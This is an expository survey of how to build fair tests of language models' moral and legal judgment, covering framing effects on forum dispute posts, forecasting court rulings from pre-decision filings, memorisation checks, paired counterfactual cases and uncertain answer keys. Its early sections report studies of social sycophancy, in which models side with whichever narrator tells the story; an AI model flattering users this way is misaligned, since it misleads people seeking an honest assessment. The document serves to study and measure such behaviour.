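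Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the models' verdicts, no more than the roughly 8 per cent that varied between runs on unchanged posts. Retelling the story in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", altered 27.3 per cent.

Most of that 27.3 per cent probably does not come from the change of speaker. Another rewrite, which kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", altered 21.3 per cent of verdicts. The instructions also varied by format, and in a separate test, having a model explain itself before giving its verdict altered 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unchanged posts. Some of the 27.3 per cent may therefore be due to the instructions.

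Verdicts changed most often in close cases. Over all the rewrites, 54.0 per cent of "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 8.9 per cent of "other at fault" verdicts. A benchmark that keeps only posts with 95 per cent agreement probably removes many of the disputes in which wording matters most, so models will look more consistent on it than they are.

Narrators could also harm their own case by defending themselves. One poster had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across the dataset, such self-justifying lines raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

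Isley and colleagues found that the blame newer models assigned changed much less between first-person and third-person versions of a post. They rewrote 200 first-person posts to call the poster "Person A" and compared how much each model blamed the poster in the two versions. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less in the first-person version, 0 if it blamed the poster more, and 0.5 if there was no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, and the open-weight Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56.

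These results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 0.5 means that a model did not favour the first-person narrator overall, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted every change. Isley and colleagues also counted it as the same verdict when a model went from an unqualified "you're in the wrong" to finding Person A "slightly" wrong. Their experiment is good evidence that current frontier models do not side with a narrator just because the narrator is the user. It does not test whether the models would notice what the narrator left out, because the retelling kept the poster's selection of facts.

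Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested models on 1,000 ELEPHANT posts whose writers the forum had judged not in the wrong, each paired with a version told by the other party. Models could only answer that the narrator was or was not in the wrong. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which they judged both narrators not in the wrong, through the programming interface that researchers normally use and through the public chat website.

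| Model | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

Finding neither side at fault is not necessarily inconsistent, though Klem and Peters regard it that way. In one pair, a 15-year-old got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother's version is about whether she was wrong to go. A reasonable person could excuse both the anger and the outing. The models also had no way to answer that nobody was at fault. The retellings add arguments as well. For example, the mother's night out becomes "much-needed" when she is the narrator.

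These problems could explain much of a rate like Gemini's 11 per cent, but hardly DeepSeek's 82 per cent. Nor can they explain why the same model gave such different results on the same texts through two interfaces. The effect of a one-sided story evidently depends on the system around the model as well as on the words. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang that audited the flipped posts, reports that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, sided with both narrators less often. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) kept the text unchanged, told models to imagine being either the narrator or the opponent, and concluded that they tended to shift blame onto the other party.

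None of these experiments used an account from the actual other party. The retellings are all based on what the poster chose to report, so they probably understate how much two honest accounts of the same dispute can differ.

### Whether moral description can be neutral

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "rude" and "brave" thick terms because they both describe and judge, unlike "wrong", which only judges. If moral language is thick throughout, it makes little sense to demand a text that does not hint at the verdict, because removing the hints would remove the moral facts. Replacing "she lied" with "she said something untrue" removes the intent to deceive, which is most of what makes lying wrong. In the ETHICS example about the clerk, "knowingly" points to the answer, but without that word the woman may just have miscounted her change.

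A test item describes a single act, so its writer can usually replace a thick term such as "cruel" with the plain facts behind it. The text could report that a man saw that a dog was in pain and kept hitting it. Defenders of the objection answer that no list of plain facts captures cruelty in general, since a surgeon or a strict coach may also knowingly cause pain, and it takes moral judgment to see which cases count. They may be right about the concept, but a test item doesn't need to define cruelty in general.

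The objection also does not cover every change of wording. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one model on a scenario in which a narrator urges a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model's estimated probability that this was clearly wrong was 37 per cent when the narrator "advised" her and 63 per cent when the narrator "commanded" her. They present this as sensitivity to framing, but a command is a different act from advice, and arguably a worse one. However, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the figure from 55 to 46 per cent, although her name has no bearing on whether the act is wrong.

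A fair test can use loaded words as long as they don't help identify the answer by themselves. "It felt cruel to hold the child down for the injection" uses a harsh word for an act that most people would accept, and a test could pair it with a serious wrong described in mild words. Psychologists have balanced wording in a similar way for human subjects, who are more reluctant to act when a dilemma uses "kill" and more willing when it emphasises "save". *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study of such dilemmas, therefore put both words in every description and replaced them in the final question with plainer verbs such as "throw" and "keep". *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* points out that standard trolley problems are also unbalanced because they describe saving five workmen at the expense of a stranger, but not saving the stranger at the expense of the workmen.

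The prompt's wording needs the same care. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly 14 models distinguished the two versions of paired statements. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the median gap was 1.00 for moral pairs and 0.37 for descriptive ones. Without "morally", the gaps were 0.71 and 0.64. Much of the models' apparently special response to moral content therefore depended on that word.

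Researchers can also test consistency, meaning whether a model judges the same act the same way under two descriptions. This requires no neutral text and no agreed verdict. Someone still has to decide which changes of wording leave the act unchanged, which can be disputed, as the "advised" and "commanded" example shows. But that is easier than deciding whether a description is neutral.

Whether it is fair to include the poster's wording also depends on what the score is supposed to show. Lourie and colleagues define their task as predicting whom a particular community would consider in the wrong. The wording is legitimate input for that task because the community read the same words. Using the same score as evidence that a model can judge the doorstep quarrel itself is a larger claim, since the voters never heard from the salesperson.

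## Building tests whose text does not contain the answer

Before choosing a text, a test builder has to decide what the test should measure. Suppose an employee claims that her dismissal was unfair. A forecasting test should give the model only what existed before the tribunal decided, including evidence that the tribunal later disbelieved. A test of applying the law can include the tribunal's findings of fact, but not its view of whether those facts made the dismissal unfair. A test of whether the employer treated her decently needs both sides' accounts, and the answer has to come from people who read the same text, because the tribunal's ruling doesn't settle that question.

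### The published recommendations

Most of the published advice is about forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride ask builders to name the system's purpose, its intended user and the stage of the case at which that user would need it. Builders should then check that the test set matches what the user would have at that stage. At a minimum, nothing in the test text should come from the judgment. ADELE, a website that predicts the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases, breaks this rule. Its users can type in their own claims, but its developers neither trained nor evaluated it on such text.

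A general language model has no single user or purpose, so the test builder has to state what claim the score should support and, for a forecasting test, the date of the forecast. The ban on text from the judgment still applies to forecasting tests, but it is too strict for a test of applying law to settled facts.

Medvedeva and McBride also allow judgments as training data, as long as the test is clean. This is safe when researchers train the model themselves and know what data it contains. A general model's training data may include the judgments used in the test, and outsiders usually cannot check. Tests of such models therefore need a check for memorisation, which the checklist lacks. Its remaining items, on explanations and possible harms, also apply to general models, although the harms depend mostly on how people use the model.

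### Documents from before the decision

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, built a large test of this kind from ordinary American lawsuits, including employment claims. They collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 cases and made a new forecast at each document. To keep the outcome out, they removed the filing that recorded it and everything else filed on or after that date. When they compared a case with similar ones, or looked up the record of a judge or law firm, they counted only cases that had ended before that case began. They trained the model on the oldest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest.

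The model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, and 61 per cent of its forecasts were right. Always predicting a settlement would have been right 45 per cent of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but only one document in twenty received such a forecast.

This design removes the judge's hindsight, but a model can still use shortcuts. A simpler version of the model, given only basic information such as the type of court, the kinds of party and the stage of the case, got 58 per cent right. Adding the content of the filings, the comparison with earlier cases and the records of judges and lawyers raised the score by three percentage points. The shortcuts don't matter to an insurer who wants the odds, but they make the score weak evidence of legal reasoning.

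The date rule may also let through text that nearly reveals the outcome. If the parties write to the court that they have agreed to settle and the judge closes the case a week later, their letter could still be in the input. The letter is fair to use because a lawyer following the case would know about it, but a benchmark builder who wants difficult forecasts should end the record earlier.

The main difficulty is getting the documents. Lera and colleagues got theirs through commercial providers. Medvedeva and McBride note that elsewhere, filings may be available only on paper, only for higher courts or only for a fee.

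### Pending cases scored after judgment

Old filings also carry a risk of contamination when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may include the judgment, news reports about it or later cases that cite it. Deleting text from the prompt cannot remove what the model learned from these sources. Replacing the parties' names makes the case harder to recognise, but unusual facts can still identify it.

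One way to test for memorisation is to ask a model for a case's outcome without giving it the case text. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a task in which a model must state whether a court affirmed or reversed the lower court, given only the case's name and citation. If a model does better than guessing on a set of cases, its other scores on them are suspect. A failure does not rule out memorisation, since the model might recognise a case from its facts but not its name. The survey also reports that models have less knowledge of local courts than of the US Supreme Court, so memorisation is probably a bigger problem in tests built from famous cases.

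Testing a model on cases decided after its training cutoff is safer. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* reports that the original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved most of the problems a coding competition site had published before that date, but not the later ones. Such a drop is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that shows no drop may still have memorised the answers, because the company may have kept training it on newer material.

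A pending case has no ruling yet, so the model cannot have read it and nobody can have slanted the text towards it. The researcher only has to record the forecast before the court rules. Medvedeva and McBride call this the most dependable design.

The US Supreme Court suits such tests well because briefs and transcripts of oral argument are available before the Court rules. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on decisions since 2010, using the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcripts. Stiglitz left out news commentary, which would have let the model copy human forecasts. Stiglitz also left out the date of the decision, which earlier forecasting systems had used. A divided court may take longer to rule, so the date can partly reveal the outcome.

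This model got 82 per cent of cases right for the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76 per cent for a website that pools human predictions. Recent terms have had only fifty to sixty such cases, so the lead amounts to three or four of them. The humans did better on the votes of individual justices, getting 80 per cent right against the model's 74. Stiglitz tested the model after the term had ended, so this was a backtest, but the model now also forecasts pending cases online. Stiglitz also mentions a study by Haim and colleagues in which general models scored between 76 and 82 per cent on the previous term with prompting alone. Those models may have been recalling outcomes rather than forecasting them, depending on when each model's training data ended.

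Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that opened in October 2025. All four models were released before then, so they could not have learned the rulings in training. They were surprisingly accurate in some respects, but much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than the specifics of each case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then decided on narrow technical grounds. A live test should therefore report the score of a baseline that predicts votes using only the side each justice usually takes.

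Testing only prominent cases would give a misleading picture of how well language models forecast rulings. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with The Economist's language-model forecasts on several of that term's most consequential cases. This is a fair contest between people and models, but it does not measure how well either would forecast the whole docket.

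A smaller test, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), gave three commercial legal AI products the same materials from one case, *Chatrie v. United States*, about a police warrant for phone-location data. It published their predictions on 17 June 2026, while the case was pending. One case is not enough to measure accuracy, but publishing predictions before the decision prevents anyone from quietly dropping a wrong one afterward.

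This design is slow and produces small samples. A model that gets 75 per cent of 58 cases right has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a year of Supreme Court cases is too small a sample to show which of two good models is better. Each case is also a fair test only for models trained before the ruling, because later models may know the outcome. If a model can search the web, the researcher has to turn search off or accept that the model may repeat commentators' predictions.

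### Both parties' statements side by side

Pre-decision documents are often one-sided. A benchmark builder can pair the employee's claim form with the employer's response, so the model must infer what happened from two conflicting accounts. The Supreme Court forecasts similarly use briefs from both sides.

For trials, the closest example is Liu and colleagues' set of Chinese civil cases, but it takes its lists of each side's evidence from finished judgments. No trial-level dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to pair the parties' original filings.

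Even original filings would reflect differences in the parties' legal help. A well-funded employer may file a polished response to a claim that the employee wrote alone, and a model could learn to favour the better writing. One side may also file nothing, as defendants did in 41 per cent of the Chinese cases. Models' predictions on that dataset changed with the order of the evidence, so the builder should run each item in both orders.

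Moral benchmarks could use the same design. So far, researchers have retold online disputes from the other person's side using only what the original poster wrote. A better test would recruit both people in a real quarrel, such as two flatmates, and have each describe it without seeing the other's account. This would be slow and expensive, and some people would refuse to take part.

### Redrafting by people who do not know the outcome

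Often the judgment is the only surviving record of a case. An assistant can then cut out the ruling and the reasons and pass the facts to a redrafter who has not seen the result. The redrafter removes loaded wording, for example by changing "failed to attend" to "did not attend" and "alleged that she wrote" to "said that she wrote". However, the facts are still the ones the judge chose to include.

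Redrafters may also guess the result and write accordingly. People who read the facts and reasons of French custody rulings guessed about nine in ten outcomes correctly. Outcomes should be harder to guess from the facts alone, but a builder can add protection by splitting each case among several redrafters, so that none reads enough to tell who won. The editor who must then make the pieces consistent should not know the outcome either.

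No legal benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to use human redrafters in this way. Builders have preferred language models because they are cheap, but the input to the model that summarised the British tribunal cases included the outcome.

### Paired cases with one decisive difference

Test builders can make leaked cues useless, without having to find them all, by writing two versions of each case that differ in one legally decisive fact and so have opposite answers. A phrase that appears in both versions points to the same answer each time, so it is wrong once. If the test gives credit only when a model gets both versions right, a model that ignores the changed fact and gives the same answer twice scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent on average.

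*PROSE* (2026), a study of models' bias towards guilty verdicts, has a language model write such pairs for criminal cases. Its instructions fix the charge and the legal doctrine first. The innocent version must keep the same case, add no unrelated people, places or harm, and change only one element of the offence. For example, a man who took a neighbour's bicycle might become a man who took it honestly believing it was his own. The model may not introduce self-defence or mental disorder, and if the charge rests on repeated acts, the change must cover all the acts that would be enough to convict. Without these rules, an edit could turn the story into a different case, with many new cues.

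The edited sentence can still contain a cue to the answer. The innocent version in *PROSE* is always the edited one, so a model that detects an awkward join between sentences could answer "innocent" without applying any law. A test should include edits that turn guilty versions into innocent ones and edits that do the reverse.

A test should also include edits that leave the answer unchanged. *LLMs on Trial* changes legally irrelevant facts in real court documents and submits each version as a separate query, so that a model cannot compare them. A model that changes its verdict after such an edit is reacting to something irrelevant. *LexFlip* (2026), which checks whether automatic measures of meaning notice small legal changes, replaces the French word for "must" with the word for "may". It acknowledges that it lacks, and needs, a control group of harmless paraphrases. Without that control,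 a system that reacts to every edit looks the same as one that recognises the important ones. *LexFlip* also warns that developers could tune a system to its template edits without making it more sensitive to law in general.

Pairing requires a lawyer to confirm that each change reverses the answer. Cases that depend on the combined weight of many small facts are hard to pair.

### New cases written to a rule

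Invented cases are not based on real judgments, so a model cannot have memorized the result and no judge has selected the facts. But an author who knows the intended answer may give it away in the text, which can happen in both moral scenarios and law exams. Ovcharov's list of benchmarks includes LEXam (2025), which uses Swiss law-school exams.

Dividing the work would help keep the answer out of the text. A program could pick facts at random from a grid, such as whether the employer investigated and whether the employee knew about the allegation, and compute the answer by applying the rule to them. A writer who does not know the rule would turn the facts into a story. Lawyers who had seen only the story would then answer independently. If they disagreed with the program, the story or the rule would need revision.

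The rule may also have more than one reasonable reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models' verdicts on the same scenarios with and without instructions on how to interpret the rule. Telling a model to read the rule broadly or narrowly often reversed its verdict. A test builder can specify the reading, or keep only the scenarios that have the same answer under every reasonable reading. The second option makes the answer key reliable but removes most of the hard questions.

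### One employment claim, from judgment to test item

Suppose an employment tribunal rejected a claim of unfair dismissal, and its judgment contains this invented passage:

> The claimant, a warehouse supervisor, failed to attend two disciplinary meetings about her timesheets. Her evidence that she never saw the invitations was not credible. The respondent reasonably concluded that she had no answer to the allegation.

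The builder wants to test the application of law to settled facts, so the finding that she saw the invitations can stay. The builder needs to remove "failed to" and "not credible" because they suggest who won, and "reasonably" because whether the employer acted reasonably is the question.

The choice of facts is harder to deal with, because the tribunal dwelt on the invitations after finding them decisive. The builder can reduce this effect by collecting the same information for every dismissal in the test: length of service, earlier warnings, the employer's investigation, notice of the allegation, meetings and any appeal. Gaps in this information can also reveal the result, since a tribunal that has found the investigation seriously inadequate may not mention the appeal. The builder should check whether a simple program can predict results from the gaps alone, and leave out any category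 whose gaps improve its predictions.

A redrafter who does not know the result then writes the item:

> Dana had supervised a warehouse for six years without a warning. Her employer suspected her of adding hours to her timesheets and compared them with the door records, which showed fewer hours. It invited her by email to two meetings about this. She read both emails and went to neither meeting. The employer dismissed her. She did not use her right to appeal.

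In the second version, the employer sent the emails to an address it knew she no longer used, and she learned of the meetings only after her dismissal. In a control version, she works in a bakery instead of a warehouse, which should not change the answer. Each version states the legal test and asks whether the dismissal was fair.

Two employment lawyers answer each version without seeing the judgment or each other's answers. If both find the first dismissal fair and the second unfair, the pair goes into the test. The tribunal's ruling is now only a cross-check. If the lawyers disagree with it on the first version, the redrafting may have left out something that mattered. Pairing also gives some protection against memorisation, since a model that repeats the real result from memory will get the second version wrong.

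Suppose the finished test has 200 pairs, with half of the original claims won and half lost. The builder should report these checks alongside the models' scores:

| Check | How to run it | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | Give every item the same answer | 50% of items, no complete pairs |
| Keyword search | Look for phrases such as "failed to" | About 50% of items |
| Masked score | Hide suspect words, then hide the same number of random words | Similar, small drops |
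| Experts | Ask lawyers who did not set the key to answer from the same text | Most pairs right |

The search has to use phrases rather than single words, because "dismissed" appears in every item. For the masked score, Ovcharov recommends using several models of different strength. The experts need enough time to read the text properly. If they still do badly, the text probably lacks information that the answer depends on, and a high score for a model would then be a reason to look for a leak.

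Another useful check is to show the models only the sentences that differ between the two versions. If they still get most pairs right, the test mainly measures whether they can recognise one bad fact about an employer. Someone should also read a sample of the answers to catch scoring errors. An earlier release of Ovcharov's benchmark marked Czech answers wrong if they contained accents, which lowered some accuracy figures by up to 90 points.

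This takes much more work than downloading judgments. At ten minutes a version, each of the two lawyers would spend about 67 hours on the 400 paired items, not counting the expert check.

### When the answer key is uncertain

Most test builders use the court's decision as the correct answer. This is safe in a forecasting test, where the model has to predict what that court decided, even if a higher court later reversed it. But if the score is supposed to show that a model understands the law, the decision is a bad answer key when it was later reversed and a doubtful one when the judges were split.

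Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, studied indeterminate labels in European Court of Human Rights cases on the right to a fair trial. A label is indeterminate if someone's intervention affected the outcome and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Chambers decided 5,902 of the cases in their dataset, and the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest body, decided 191. They treated only the Grand Chamber's decisions as certain, because the Grand Chamber might have decided the Chamber cases differently.

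They then trained a language model under nine different rules for handling the Chamber cases. One rule kept the Chamber's decision, which is the normal practice. Another left out the Chamber cases, and a third gave each one the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case. Several used the judges' votes, for example by counting a case as a violation if at least one judge had voted for a violation, or by keeping only unanimous decisions. For one ordinary Chamber case, the average prediction of a violation was 0.93 under the one-vote rule and 0.02 under the unanimous rule.

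Part of this spread probably arose because the training sets began with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and the one-vote rule turned every split non-violation into a violation. The models also performed poorly. Those trained in the normal way did no better than guessing on the Grand Chamber test set, which had only 34 cases. The experiment is good evidence that the labelling rule can change a model's answers, but it cannot show which rule is best, and Steging and Zbiegień do not claim it does.

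Settlements raise a similar problem, because labelling them as wins or losses requires a verdict that no court gave. Lera and colleagues treated settlement as a separate outcome, which works for forecasting how a lawsuit will end but not for testing who should have won. They also warn that courts' administrative outcome codes are often wrong, so they took outcomes from the filings instead.

Even a clear loss can be a misleading label, because a claim that failed for lack of evidence does not show that a similar claim should fail on its merits. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) object to reducing a case to whether a party won. Careful benchmark designers would record the grounds for each decision, the votes and any later appeal, and report scores on unanimous and split decisions separately.

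### What a correct verdict shows about reasoning

Even with a reliable answer key, a benchmark tests only the verdict. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, argue that a program's success rate on past cases is not the probability that it is right about a case whose details the judge knows. Suppose 80 per cent of people with Italian first names are Italian. If all we know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, it is reasonable to put the chance that he is Italian at 80 per cent, but not once we learn that he has a Dutch surname.

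Bex and Prakken were writing about judges, but their argument also limits what a benchmark can show. A score of 80 per cent describes a set of cases, and the model may have reached any one of its correct verdicts on irrelevant grounds. Paired cases test for two mistakes that, according to Bex and Prakken, a program working from word patterns can make. It can miss a small difference in wording that matters in law, or react to one that does not.

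They concluded that a prediction is useful to a judge only if it comes with an explanation in legal terms, which text-based programs could not give. Current language models readily write such explanations, so the question now is whether the stated reasons influenced the model's verdict.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests this by keeping the facts of a case and changing the legal provision the question asks about. For example, if prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent, a model asked about the right to private life should probably find a violation. If it finds one just as readily when asked about the right to a fair trial, it is probably reacting to the unpleasant facts. The study also checks whether the model names the right provision and whether it has already settled on an answer internally before naming it. Two provisions can properly lead to the same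 verdict, so the study's clearest evidence comes from cases in which the correct answers differ.

Claims about legal or moral reasoning require grading the reasons as well as the predictions, which a pure forecasting test does not. Bex and Prakken argue that legal experts must grade the reasons because no standard answer exists. They compare this to the evaluation of MYCIN, a medical program, in which experts rated the quality of its diagnoses and treatment advice.

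Experts could use older legal software to decide what to look for. Santosh and colleagues describe HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade secrets law in three steps. One side cites the most similar precedent, the other points out differences and offers a counterexample, and the first side replies. In Dana's case, a grader could check whether a model's argument that the dismissal was fair also addresses her six years without a warning.

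The graders should not know how the tribunal ruled, because they may otherwise favor reasons that reach the same result. They also should not base their marking guide on the judgment, since the tribunal wrote its reasons to support the ruling.
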